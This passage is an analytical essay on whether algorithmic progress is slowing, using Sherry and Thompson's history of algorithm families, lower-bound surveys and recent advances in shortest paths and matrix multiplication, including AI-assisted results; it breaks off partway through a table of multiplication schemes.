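The following model is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the first algorithm for a problem takes a number of steps proportional to a power of n, such as n³. Tuning lowers the leading constant, and asymptotic discoveries lower the exponent. Let D be the total reduction in the exponent so far, so that D = 1 once researchers have gone from n³ to n². Let C be the natural logarithm of the speedup from tuning. Then

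ln(speedup over the first algorithm) = C + D ln n.

Over a short period, this grows by

change in C + (change in D) × ln n + D × (change in ln n).

The tuning term, the change in C, is the same at every problem size. The discovery term is (change in D) × ln n, where the change in D is the reduction in the exponent from new discoveries and n is the problem size. The rare-breakthrough objection concerns the change in D, and the asymptotic-gains argument concerns ln n. Because these factors are multiplied, a fall in one can cancel a rise in the other.

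The size term, D × (change in ln n), measures how much the gain from past discoveries has increased because problems have grown. It requires no new discoveries and is zero when n is held fixed.

### Growth without discoveries

The size term can be large. Suppose researchers long ago replaced an n³ algorithm with one that runs in time proportional to n, so D = 2, and problem sizes double every two years. Then ln n rises by 0.35 a year and the size term is 0.69, so the advantage over the original n³ method doubles every year even though the current program gets no faster.

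Measurements of AI training can show the same effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) considered a series of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, each trained with more computation than the one before. All had a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Extrapolating from small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the compute-equivalent gain of these models over LSTMs, an older type of network, would grow by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers would stay at twofold.

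Researchers can miss how an improvement's benefit changes with scale if they assume that every improvement works like tuning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes, in its main estimate of algorithmic progress, that a new method saves the same proportion of training computation at every scale. An appendix considers the alternative that new methods change how quickly capabilities rise with computation, so the gain can vary with scale.

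Even a comparison of two algorithms can give two different measures of progress. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* compares two definitions: the computation new algorithms save in matching old ones, and the extra computation old algorithms would need to match new ones. Suppose an n^1.5 method replaces an n² method. With a trillion steps, the old method can handle a million items, and the new one can do the same job in a billion steps, a 1,000-fold saving. But with a trillion steps, the new method can handle 100 million items, which would take the old one 10,000 times as many steps. The speedup is √n in both cases, but n is a million in the first and 100 million in the second.

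Measuring progress as the yearly speedup at a given problem size excludes the gains that come from problems growing larger. Growth in problem size still matters, because discovering an asymptotically faster algorithm gives a larger speedup at larger sizes.

### How much must problems grow?

If the average reduction in the exponent stays the same, the discovery term is proportional to the discovery rate times ln n, where n is the problem size. When the discovery rate halves, ln n has to double to keep the term constant. Since 2 ln n = ln n², the problem size has to be squared. A field whose problems have a million items would need problems with a trillion, and if the discovery rate halved again, the field would need problems with 10²⁴ items.

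If problem size doubles every two years, it takes 40 years to grow from a million items to a trillion, and another 80 to reach 10²⁴. At a million items, ln n rises by about 2.5% a year, but at a trillion it rises by only 1.25%. The discovery term shrinks whenever the discovery rate falls by a larger percentage than ln n rises, and the two arguments conflict over which percentage is larger. As problems grow, the same doubling rate offsets a smaller and smaller yearly decline in discoveries.

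The model's frequency can come from Sherry and Thompson's data, in which algorithm families moved from n² to linear time with an average probability of 0.5% per year from 1940 to 2019. For a problem with a million items, such a move brings a millionfold speedup, but it is so rare that its average contribution is only about 7% a year. At a trillion items, the contribution is about 15%. If the probability fell to 0.25% as problems grew from a million to a trillion items, the contribution would still be about 7%.

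The squaring rule is exact only for simple reductions in the exponent. Many discoveries also add or remove a logarithmic factor, which can make the required growth smaller or much larger. Going from n² to n log n gives a 50,000-fold speedup at a million items. If the number of such discoveries halved, problems would have to grow to about 92 billion items to compensate, compared with a trillion under the squaring rule. Going from n log n to n gives only a 20-fold speedup at a million items, and compensating for half as many of these discoveries would take about 10¹²⁰ items, more than any real problem will reach.

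Sherry and Thompson's results also suggest that the gains in real families rise somewhat faster than ln n. Their median family improved by 6% a year at a thousand items, 15% at a million and 28% at a billion. If every improvement only reduced the exponent, 6% at a thousand items would imply about 12% at a million and 19% at a billion. Logarithmic factors in the running times probably explain part of the difference, and the median family may differ from size to size.

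### The same rise in share can mean faster or slower progress

Suppose programmers make ten tuning improvements a year, each of which makes a program 5% faster, and theorists reduce the exponent in its running time by 0.5 once every 20 years. Tuning adds 10 × ln 1.05 = 0.488 a year to the logarithm of the program's speed. On an input of a million items, each exponent reduction makes the program 1,000 times faster, which adds an average of (0.5 ÷ 20) × ln 1,000,000 = 0.345 a year. Together they add 0.833, so the program becomes e^0.833, or 2.3, times as fast each year on average. Asymptotic improvements account for 41% of that total.

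The table compares this starting point with three scenarios in which problems have grown to a trillion items. In every row, n stays fixed during the year, so the size term is zero.

| Case | Problem size | Tuning term | Discovery term | Asymptotic share | Yearly speed multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 0.488 | 0.345 | 41% | 2.3 |
| Discoveries and tuning continue at the same rate | 1 trillion | 0.488 | 0.691 | 59% | 3.25 |
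| Discoveries halve | 1 trillion | 0.488 | 0.345 | 41% | 2.3 |
| Discoveries and tuning both halve | 1 trillion | 0.244 | 0.345 | 59% | 1.8 |

The asymptotic share rises from 41% to 59% whether discoveries and tuning continue at the same rate or both slow to half that rate, but progress speeds up in the first case and slows down in the second.

The two arguments differ over tuning. Total progress equals the tuning term divided by one minus the asymptotic share, so when the share rises from 41% to 59%, progress slows only if the tuning term falls by more than about 29%. Defenders of the rare-breakthrough objection therefore have to show that it has fallen by more than that.

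If these programs were always timed on a million items, the asymptotic share would be 41% whether neither source declined or both halved. The yearly speed multiple would stay at 2.3 in the first case and drop to 1.5 in the second. A fixed problem size is good for detecting a decline in research output, but it hides the extra value that discoveries have for people with larger problems.

### Does problem size affect the discovery rate?

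The model treats n and the discovery rate as independent, but larger problems may lead to more discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay about AI training, argues that some methods become easier to find as experiments use more computation. A new method has to beat a carefully tuned existing one. If its advantage grows with scale, a large experiment can reveal that advantage even in a poor implementation. Delay can also make a discovery more valuable. In the essay's example, a method that would give a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain if found later and used with more computation.

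Incentives could have a similar effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep using more computation. They would have had little reason to look for methods that needed more computation than they could get, and no way to test them.

This link is probably weaker for textbook algorithms. A theorist can prove that a method takes n log n steps without running it on a large input, so the proof does not depend on faster computers. More theorists may still work on the question as problems get larger.

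Fishing-out pushes the discovery rate the other way. Cunningham and colleagues apply a standard formula from growth economics to algorithms:

yearly increase in efficiency = L^λ × A^(1−β).

The yearly growth rate of efficiency can be written as L^λ × A^(−β), where A is the current level of efficiency, L is the amount of research labor, λ sets how much extra labor helps, and β sets how quickly progress gets harder. If β is only 0.1, a thousandfold increase in efficiency halves the growth rate unless L^λ doubles. Bloom and colleagues' findings on other industries correspond to a β well above zero. Cunningham and colleagues also report that studies of software and AI algorithms do not find that past progress alone is enough to make later progress accelerate.

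This formula does not include problem size, n. It describes the overall difficulty of progress, so it cannot show whether a slowdown comes from fewer discoveries or from smaller ones. That difference affects whether larger problems can compensate for the slowdown, because growth in n multiplies the value of discoveries but leaves gains from tuning unchanged.

### Irregular progress is not always slow

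The yearly rates in the worked example are averages that no single year would match. At a million items, the program becomes 1.6 times as fast in an ordinary year, from tuning alone, and more than 1,600 times as fast in a year with a discovery. Sherry and Thompson similarly contrast hardware, which improved smoothly, with algorithms, whose improvements they call "large, but infrequent."

It is therefore hard to tell from one problem whether discoveries have become rarer. If they arrive at random, once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in a given 20-year period is 37%. If the rate halved, the chance would be 61%, so 20 years without a discovery is only weak evidence of a decline.

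With a hundred such problems, the irregularities largely average out. Researchers would make about 50 discoveries in an average decade, and between 43 and 57 in about two-thirds of decades. If the discovery rate halved, the expected number would fall to 25, and the change would be obvious within a decade.

This calculation assumes that discoveries on different problems are independent. They are not fully independent, because one new technique can improve several algorithms within a few years, and this makes the average less smooth. A smooth average also doesn't help someone who depends on a single algorithm, since an engineer who needs a faster maximum flow algorithm gains nothing from a breakthrough in sorting.

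### The long-run limit

A lower bound limits how far D can rise. If the first algorithm takes n³ steps and every possible algorithm has to read all n items, D can never exceed 2. In the worked example, where the exponent falls by 0.5 every 20 years, researchers would reach this limit after 80 years. If they made discoveries half as often, they would reach it after 160 years, with the same total speedup at any given n.

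Once D reaches its limit, the discovery term is zero no matter how large problems become. After that, only tuning can make the program faster at a given problem size, unless researchers change the problem itself.

Matrix chain multiplication is an algorithm family that has reached its limit. The problem is to find the order of multiplying a sequence of matrices that takes the least arithmetic. In an example from Liu, multiplying three small matrices takes 432 multiplications in one order and 280 in the other. Checking every order takes exponential time. Researchers had an n³ method by 1973 and an n log n method by the early 1980s, and in the 1990s they proved that no algorithm could have a lower growth rate.

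The asymptotic-gains argument is strongest for the move from exponential time to n³. This move is an exception to the model, because no finite reduction in an exponent can turn 2ⁿ into n³. The logarithm of the speedup grows roughly in proportion to n instead of ln n. At n = 100, the speedup is about 10²⁴. If there were half as many discoveries of this kind, n would have to rise only to about 183 to make up for it, instead of to 10,000 as in the model.

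At a billion steps a second, however, a program that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps would run for about 40 trillion years, so nobody ever used the slow version at that size. The discovery made the problem solvable rather than making anyone's working program 10²⁴ times faster. Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential method to another as no improvement, since the program cannot finish either way at the sizes they consider.

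An algorithm family can move from exponential to polynomial time only once. These moves explain why 14% of Sherry and Thompson's families improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, but Liu found only 4 families out of 113 in which an exponential improvement might still be possible. Some of the lower bounds Liu collected (15%) depend on unproven conjectures and could turn out to be wrong. Unless those conjectures fail, these moves will matter much less to future progress on these problems than they did in the past.

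### The facts that decide the matter

Whether progress slows depends on how quickly the discovery rate is falling and whether the average discovery still reduces the exponent as much as it used to. The number of people who can make these discoveries will affect how the discovery rate changes.

Measurements of working software can show how much of its speedup comes from tuning, new discoveries and older published algorithms, and whether tuning has declined. Resolving the conflict also requires knowing how fast the problem size n grows in practice. Growth in n can make up for only a slow decline in discoveries if it is exponential, and if n stays the same, problem size cannot make up for any decline.

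## How often asymptotic improvements are found, and how large they are

The best evidence on how fast the discovery rate has fallen is Sherry and Thompson's history of algorithms, which dates each asymptotic improvement.

### What Sherry and Thompson counted

Sherry and Thompson chose their problems from textbooks because a survey that starts from famous breakthroughs will find rapid progress. They compared course syllabuses from 20 leading universities and picked 11 subfields that most of them cover, including combinatorics, databases, cryptography and bioinformatics. For each subfield, they took one prominent textbook per decade since the 1960s. Some subfields are too young to have early textbooks, so the total was 57. They kept a problem if a textbook's authors thought it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper had addressed it. The research requirement excludes teaching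 exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

Besides approximate algorithms, their record leaves out quantum algorithms, methods that spread the same work over more processors, and methods that only save memory. It also leaves out every constant-factor improvement, so it can show whether asymptotic improvements have become rarer, but not whether they make up a growing share of progress. Measuring that share would take a matching record of constant-factor improvements in the same families.

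Asymptotic improvements are a minority even among published algorithms. The 113 algorithm families have an average of eight algorithms each, but only 1.44 asymptotic improvements after the first algorithm. That makes 163 improvements from 1940 to 2019, or about two a year across all families.

### Discoveries have become rarer

The 1970s were the most productive decade, when researchers founded 23 algorithm families and improved 34% of those already known. For example, they found faster ways to arrange a search tree so that the average lookup is as short as possible, a problem that takes exponential time by brute force. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a polynomial-time method, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one that takes n log n time, still the best growth rate for an exact answer. The number of new families and the share of existing ones improved both fell in later decades. Liu, whose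 thesis reuses the same history, reports that only 7% of families improved in the 2010s.

The counts depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between families. In an earlier draft, Sherry and Thompson counted 128 families, with 25 founded in the 1970s and 30% improved in that decade. The decline appears in both versions.

The fall in new families is weaker evidence than the fall in improvements, because a problem first posed in 2005 has had little time to reach a textbook. Recent decades would therefore show fewer new families even if researchers posed new problems as often as before. This bias has less effect on the share of known families that improve, although Liu points out that textbook problems are likely to be well studied and so to have less room for improvement than others.

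A fall from 34% to 7% per decade is nearly fivefold. Under the simple model in the previous section, the logarithm of the problem size would have to rise by the same factor to keep the average yearly gain constant. A problem with a thousand items in the 1970s would have to grow to almost 400 trillion today. Few if any real problems have grown that much, so across all families, larger problems have probably not made up for rarer discoveries. The calculation assumes that the average discovery still lowers the exponent by as much as it used to, and it does not distinguish families that nobody can improve from those that nobody has improved lately.

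From 1940 to 2019, an n³ algorithm had a 1.55% chance per year of being replaced by an n² one. For a problem with a million items, that contributes an average improvement of 24% a year, compared with 7% for the rarer move from n² to linear time. Both averages include the 1970s, when such improvements were more common than in later decades, so they probably overstate what a user can expect now.

### How large the improvements are

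Sherry and Thompson compared each family's average yearly speedup with that of processors from 1978 to 2017, as measured by a standard benchmark.

| Problem size | Yearly speedup of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family beats hardware only above about a trillion items.

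Problem size affects some algorithm families far more than others. Just under half improved little or not at all even at a billion items, and those with no asymptotic improvement gain nothing from larger problems. Fourteen percent gained enormously, mostly by moving from exponential to polynomial time. The asymptotic-gains argument is mainly about the families in between. As problems grow from a thousand items to a billion, the share of families that outpace hardware rises by 25 percentage points, or about 27 families.

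Part of the difference comes from how fast each family's first algorithm was. In 31% of families the first algorithm took exponential time, and in another 50% it took polynomial time of n² or higher. The remaining 19% started at n log n or better, which left little room for improvement.

Almost half the families are close to zero and the median family is just above them, so a different choice of families might have changed the median a lot. However, the medians in the earlier draft were also 6%, 15% and 28%.

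These rates are averages over the whole period from a family's first algorithm to its current best. A family that improved enormously in 1975 and never again still has a high rate. The typical family did not improve at all in most years, even though the median rate is 15% a year.

### What the check on leading constants covers

Including leading constants barely changed the speedups in the 65% of algorithm families where Sherry and Thompson could check them. Only 11% of the papers state how many steps their algorithms take, so Sherry and Thompson worked out others from pseudocode, the informal program that usually accompanies a new algorithm. For example, they counted 4n steps for counting sort because it has four loops that each run through n items.

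This is good evidence that constants do not usually cancel the gain over a family's whole history. But comparing only the first and last algorithms cannot show whether a particular step between them was useful when it appeared. Constants may also cancel more of the gain in the families that could not be checked, since a complicated algorithm's operations are harder to count and it is more likely to have a large constant. In matrix multiplication, for example, Strassen's exponent implies a 5.9-fold speedup over the schoolbook method at 10,000 rows, but by the operation counts given earlier the real saving is about 1.7-fold.

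Step counts also exclude memory. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, by the same research group, extended the survey to 118 families and found that in 17% of them no single algorithm is best for both time and memory, so some users need more memory to benefit from an improvement in the running-time record. That share has risen by about 1.8 percentage points per decade. In nearly 80% of families, researchers have never lowered the growth rate of memory use, although most needed little memory from the start.

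### Have the problems been solved?

Sherry and Thompson suggested that the decline might be due to algorithms already being optimal, a shortage of easy ideas, or a move to approximation. To test the first explanation, Liu searched the literature for lower bounds and divided each family's best known running time by its best lower bound. This ratio is constant for the 64% of families that Liu judged optimal, and grows more slowly than n for the 15% judged close to optimal. Liu combined the two groups, which total 79%, in reporting that "over three-quarters" of families were close to optimal. In a later keynote, *Algorithm Improvement*, Thompson counted only the optimal families and described them as nearly two-thirds. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, summarizes a talk in which Jayson Lynch, a member of the same group, put the share at 65% and said that progress on exact algorithms for a single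 processor may be slowing as a result.

The group's figures differ. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* puts the optimal share at around half, while the memory survey, published five months earlier, repeats 64%. Liu counts NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, as optimal, which may explain the difference. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial algorithm exists for these problems. Among the 82 families whose upper and lower bounds are both polynomial, 50 have matching bounds, or 44% of the full 113.

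"Close to optimal" is also a generous description, because it covers any gap smaller than a factor of n. That includes matrix multiplication, for which Liu's lower bound is the time needed to read the matrices. At 10,000 rows, the best exponent known in 2021 gives a running time about 30 times that bound, ignoring constants.

Some of the lower bounds counted in these totals are uncertain. For maximum flow, Liu lists a bound of n², where n is the problem size, which depends on an unproven conjecture. As listed, the bound conflicts with the 2022 algorithm whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of links. It probably applies to a harder version of the problem, because otherwise the conjecture, which is widely believed, would be false. One doubtful entry hardly changes a count of 113 families, but 15% of Liu's bounds depend on unproven conjectures, including every new one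 since the 2000s.

### How much of the decline does optimality explain?

If 64% of families had no room for improvement in the 2010s, as Liu's figures indicate, then the 7% that improved were roughly 19% of the families still open to improvement. In the 1970s, 34% of open families improved, or more if some families were already closed. The discovery rate among open families therefore fell by a factor of about 1.75 or more, compared with nearly five among all families. Having no room left for improvement probably explains a large part of the decline, but not all of it.

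A problem with a thousand items in the 1970s would have to grow to only about 180,000 to offset a 1.75-fold fall in the rate of discovery, which takes 15 years if problem sizes double every two years. If a quarter of families were already closed in the 1970s, the fall is 2.3-fold and the problem would need about 10 million items, or 27 years of growth. Either amount of growth is plausible over four decades. Larger problems may well have compensated for rarer discoveries in families that still have room for improvement, provided that each discovery lowered the exponent as much as before, but they cannot do so in closed families.

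The rest of the decline could mean that the remaining ideas are harder to find, as the rare-breakthrough objection holds, or that fewer people are looking. We can't separate these explanations using Sherry and Thompson's data, which don't include how many researchers worked on each problem. Bloom and colleagues needed estimates of research effort to show that each chip researcher contributes less than before.

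### Did researchers move to approximation?

Approximation can save many steps. In a network where all links have the same length, many exact methods for finding the shortest route between every pair of n points take n³ steps. A method that Aingworth and others published in 1999 can be wrong by up to two links, but takes about n^2.5 √(log n) steps. In a network of a million points, that is roughly 220 times fewer steps.

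*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* counts improvements from approximation algorithms across 118 problems. In each decade since the 1970s, between 8% and 12% of the problems improved this way. In the 2010s, 7% of problems gained a better exact algorithm, so at most 19% improved by either route, compared with 34% from exact algorithms alone in the 1970s. Approximation has therefore made up for some of the decline in exact improvements, but not most of it. Approximation may have drawn researchers away from exact algorithms, but Sherry and Thompson note that theorists may instead have turned to it because exact algorithms had stopped improving.

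The gains from approximation are concentrated in a few problems. Approximation brought a significant asymptotic improvement to about a fifth of the 118 problems surveyed, and between 85% and 90% show no noticeable yearly speedup over exact methods at any problem size or error tolerance in the survey. The gains can be very large where they do occur, since between a quarter and a third of the problems that take longer than polynomial time to solve exactly can be approximated in polynomial time. Approximation also raises the share of problems solvable in linear time from 35% to 43%, which matters most for very large inputs.

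Effort may also have gone into parallel algorithms, which divide work among many processors. A thesis by Damian Tontici, listed on Algorithm Wiki, the group's public database, found that more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones since the 1980s. Most of these methods shorten the wait by a factor that depends on the number of processors, typically 10 to 100 on a personal computer and up to about a million on a supercomputer, but they do not reduce the total work. Improvements in parallel algorithms also peaked in the 1980s, so approximation is the only one of the three kinds still growing.

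### Advances since 2019

Sherry and Thompson's record ends in 2019. At the rate of the 2010s, five or six of their algorithm families would have improved between then and late 2026, so a few well-known advances do not show that the decline has ended. Those advances are better evidence of how large the remaining improvements can be.

The largest is the 2022 maximum-flow algorithm, with its 95-fold speedup on a network of a million links.

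In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-digit whole numbers in about n log n steps. For most of the time since 1971, the best known growth rate had been n log n log log n. The extra factor, log log n, is only about 5 for numbers with a billion binary digits. Many researchers believe that n log n is the limit, but nobody has proved it. The n log n lower bound in Liu's list applies only to a restricted version of the problem, in which the algorithm must produce each digit of the answer before it sees the next digits of the input.

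### Shortest paths

Dijkstra's algorithm visits the points of a network in order of their distance from the starting point. Sorting n points takes on the order of n log n steps, so any faster method has to find the distances without sorting the points. In 2024 Haeupler and others proved that Dijkstra's algorithm is optimal if the answer must include that order, but a user who wants only the distances doesn't need it.

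Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025) used that freedom in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* to produce the method described in the first section. It works on directed networks, in which links can run one way, and its running time on a sparse network grows as n (log n)^(2/3). Four of the five researchers had already beaten the sorting barrier for undirected networks in 2023, with a method that relies on random choices. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) followed in February, and *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) in September.

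Four discoveries in three years is unusual for a problem as old as shortest paths, but the speedups are small. Ignoring constant factors, at a billion points the 2023 method is about 2.5 times faster than Dijkstra's and the 2025 method about 3.1 times. The September 2026 method improves on the 2023 one by the fourth root of (log log n ÷ log log log n), which is about 1.2. Going from a million points to a billion raises the 2025 method's speedup only from 2.7 to 3.1. Together, the four discoveries contribute less than reducing an exponent by 0.1 would, which gives an eightfold speedup at a billion points.

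### The matrix multiplication exponent

Matrix multiplication has the best documented sequence of improvements. Theorists describe progress by the exponent ω, the smallest number such that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in O(n^(ω+ε)) arithmetic operations for every ε > 0. The table shows each result's speedup over the previous row for 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, ignoring constants. It omits several results between 1969 and 1990.

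| Date | Best known exponent | Speedup over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 5.9 |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 53 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 1.04 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 1.0015 |
| October 2026 | 2.371159 | 1.0002 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 3.05 |

From 1990 to 2025, matrix multiplication algorithms got faster by about 0.1% a year. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2024), in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*, explain that every improvement since 1986 had used Strassen's laser method. It starts from a structured calculation that takes few operations and contains many small matrix products with shared variables. Setting some of the variables to zero leaves separate products, which give an upper bound on the operations needed for a large one. According to *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026), Strassen's first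 use of the method gave an exponent of 2.479. Coppersmith and Winograd strengthened the method and started from a different calculation, which gave 2.388, and analyzing two copies of that calculation together gave 2.376.

Later researchers mostly analyzed the same starting point in finer detail, which turns the search for a better exponent into a large numerical optimization problem. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reformulated the problem so that they could solve larger cases, and refined their optimizer with an AI system that writes and tests programs. They lowered the exponent by 0.00016. Two months later, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered it by another 0.000018. The sequence looks like fishing-out, because researchers kept working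 on one pool of ideas and each discovery was smaller than the last.

The drop to 2.25, or 9/4, came from a different source. An OpenAI model produced the proof, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) reworked it in standard terms and extended it to every number system in which division is possible. The proof starts from a fast way to multiply polynomials. Two polynomials with ten coefficients each can be multiplied using 19 multiplications, instead of the 100 needed to multiply every pair of coefficients. Their product has only 19 coefficients, so we can evaluate both polynomials at 19 points, multiply the two values at each point and reconstruct the product from the results.

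The simplest polynomial products are also matrix products. Multiplying a constant by a polynomial with b coefficients is the same calculation as multiplying a single number by a row of b numbers. The proof packs many of these small matrix products into larger polynomial multiplications, which take little computation, and then combines the small products into one large square matrix product.

Other researchers soon confirmed the bound in different ways. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the original proof with a tool from Coppersmith and Winograd's work. The original proof establishes the exponent without constructing an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplies an explicit one. The method is still impractical for matrices of ordinary size.

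This history supports both sides of the dispute over fishing-out. For 35 years, work on matrix multiplication brought almost no asymptotic progress, and in September 2026 an observer could reasonably have expected only further changes in the exponent's fourth or fifth decimal place. A new approach then reduced the exponent enough to give a threefold gain at 10,000 rows and a more than fivefold gain at a million. But that approach may already be exhausted. Amanov and colleagues proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can bring the exponent below 9/4. For some rectangular matrices, the same ingredients already reach the limit. Multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² one now takes barely more than n⁴ steps, and no method can take fewer than n⁴ because the answer has n⁴ entries.

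The exponent for multiplying square matrices may have reached its limit too. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a claimed proof, again produced by one of its models, that no exact method can have an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that Scott Aaronson, who studies computational complexity, was most surprised by the prospect of proving any limit above 2. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims must be wrong. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) that the computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof covers only methods that never divide, and that nobody had announced an independent check of the full proof when the article appeared.

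If Sun is right, theorists could still find up to a tenfold speedup at 10,000 rows. If OpenAI's proof holds, matrix multiplication will join the closed families, where only constant-factor improvements remain, less than two months after its largest improvement since 1990.

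## Who finds asymptotic improvements, and whether AI adds to them

Discoveries have fallen since the 1970s, and much of the fall is because many problems already have optimal algorithms. A shortage of researchers may explain the rest. The rare-breakthrough objection assumes that only a few researchers can find asymptotic improvements and that their number cannot grow much.

### Who made the important algorithms

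Thompson, Ge and Sherry (2020), in *Building the algorithm commons*, traced who discovered the algorithms in an early version of Sherry and Thompson's history. They listed about 300 algorithms that were either the first to solve a problem or an improvement on the best existing method. They dropped the 40% that were brute-force methods or whose origins were lost, as with some from ancient Greece. That left 180 advances by more than 400 people, whose countries and institutions they recorded.

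People born in the United States made 38% of the advances, but people working there made 64%. Universities and other public or non-profit institutions produced 82%. Five universities (Stanford, MIT, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Illinois) accounted for 19%, and IBM, Bell Labs and the RAND Corporation for another 11%.

The count of 400 discoverers in about 70 years is weak evidence that few people had the ability to make these advances. With 180 advances and two or three people behind each, the total would be about 400 whether a thousand people could have made them or a million. To measure how scarce the talent is, Thompson and colleagues would also have needed to count the researchers who tried and failed.

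The geography of algorithm discovery suggests that opportunity matters a great deal. According to MIT CSAIL's *Study: computing is made in America*, North America and Europe have 15% of the world's population but contributed more than three-quarters of the algorithms studied. That is at least 17 times as many per person as the rest of the world, too large a gap for inborn talent to explain. A country's GDP also predicted its contribution better than its population did. Thompson and colleagues raise the possibility of "lost Einsteins", talented people in poorer countries who never get the chance to do this work. But their sample may exaggerate the gap because it starts from textbooks, whose authors may have overlooked work published outside those regions.

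The study therefore measures where researchers could work more than how many people were capable of the work, and it gives no reason to think that number is fixed. MIT FutureTech, Thompson's research group, describes the American lead fading as Europe recovered from the war and Asia grew. Over the same decades, the share of algorithm families improved fell from 34% to 7%. If more countries were producing discoverers during this decline, a shrinking supply of people is unlikely to have caused it. Harder problems and algorithms that are already optimal fit the pattern better.

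### Repeated discoveries and long gaps

If several people found the same algorithm independently, none of them was indispensable. The fast Fourier transform is the best-known example. A Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Computing it directly takes on the order of n² steps for n samples. By 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey had a method that takes on the order of n log n steps, about 50,000 times fewer for a million samples, ignoring constants. Syracuse University's *Pulling Back the Curtain on the 20th Century’s Most Important Algorithms* connects their work to the physicist Richard Garwin's need to detect Russian nuclear tests. Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out essentially the same method around 1805, in a paper published only after his death, and several others found versions of it in between. For most of those 160 years, the method was rarely used because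 few people needed it or knew of it, not because it was too hard to find.

In other cases, the discoveries came only a few years apart. Yefim Dinitz published a maximum-flow algorithm in the Soviet Union in 1970, and Jack Edmonds and Richard Karp published a closely related one in 1972. Between 1968 and 1974, researchers in speech recognition, biology and computer science separately found the n² method for aligning sequences.

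Suppose ten teams are capable of a discovery, and each would need 100 years on average if it worked alone. With all ten working on it, the average wait for the first success is ten years. If one team quits, the wait rises to about 11 years, and if ten equally good teams join, it falls to five. There is about a one in six chance that another of the original teams would have made the same discovery within two years of the first.

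If instead only one team is capable and it needs ten years on average, the wait is the same, but losing that team ends progress on the problem, and adding less able teams doesn't speed it up. No second team makes the same discovery. Repeated discovery is therefore evidence that a field has spare talent. It also means that some effort is duplicated, so doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of discoveries.

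Once a team publishes a breakthrough, its rivals stop looking, so we never learn how close they were. A long gap that ends this way, such as the 43-year gap in maximum flow, is therefore weak evidence that only one team was capable of ending it. Repeated success by the same people is stronger evidence that capable researchers are scarce. Largely the same people developed the 2023 and 2025 shortest-path methods, so their expertise was evidently hard to replace, at least for a few years.

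Discoveries that need only known techniques and a reason to look for them tend to be made more than once, but solving the hardest open problems may depend on a handful of specialists. AI could matter most for those problems if it can do what the specialists do.

### How a small trick lowers an exponent

Much of the AI work on algorithms concerns matrix multiplication, where a finite search can produce an asymptotic improvement. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven, by multiplying sums of entries and then adding and subtracting the products.

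Strassen's saving of one multiplication in eight is a constant-factor improvement for 2 × 2 matrices, but it grows with matrix size because his formulas also work when the entries are themselves matrices. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices can each be divided into four 512 × 512 blocks, and applying the formulas to the blocks takes seven block products instead of eight. Each of these products can be divided in the same way, and after ten rounds the blocks are single numbers. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* (2026) gives the total as 7¹⁰ multiplications instead of 8¹⁰, or about 282 million instead of 1.07 billion.

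Each doubling of the matrix size n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the number of multiplications grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807, instead of n³. The extra additions raise the leading constant but not the exponent. In general, recursively applying a scheme that multiplies two m × m matrices with r multiplications gives an exponent of log r ÷ log m.

The scheme must not assume that xy equals yx, because that is true of numbers but not of matrices. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of numbers with only 46 multiplications, but it assumes this, so it cannot be applied to blocks.

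### From AlphaTensor to a new exponent

Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, announced in 2022, treated the search for matrix multiplication schemes as a game and learned to play it by trial and error. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The company's researchers also used it to find schemes that ran faster on particular chips, which is a constant-factor gain.

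In 2025 its successor AlphaEvolve, which writes and tests programs, found a scheme for multiplying matrices of complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications. The table shows the result of applying each scheme recursively.

| Scheme | Multiplications for 4 × 4 | Exponent | Multiplications for 1,024 × 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 3 | 1.07 billion |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | 2.807 | 282 million |
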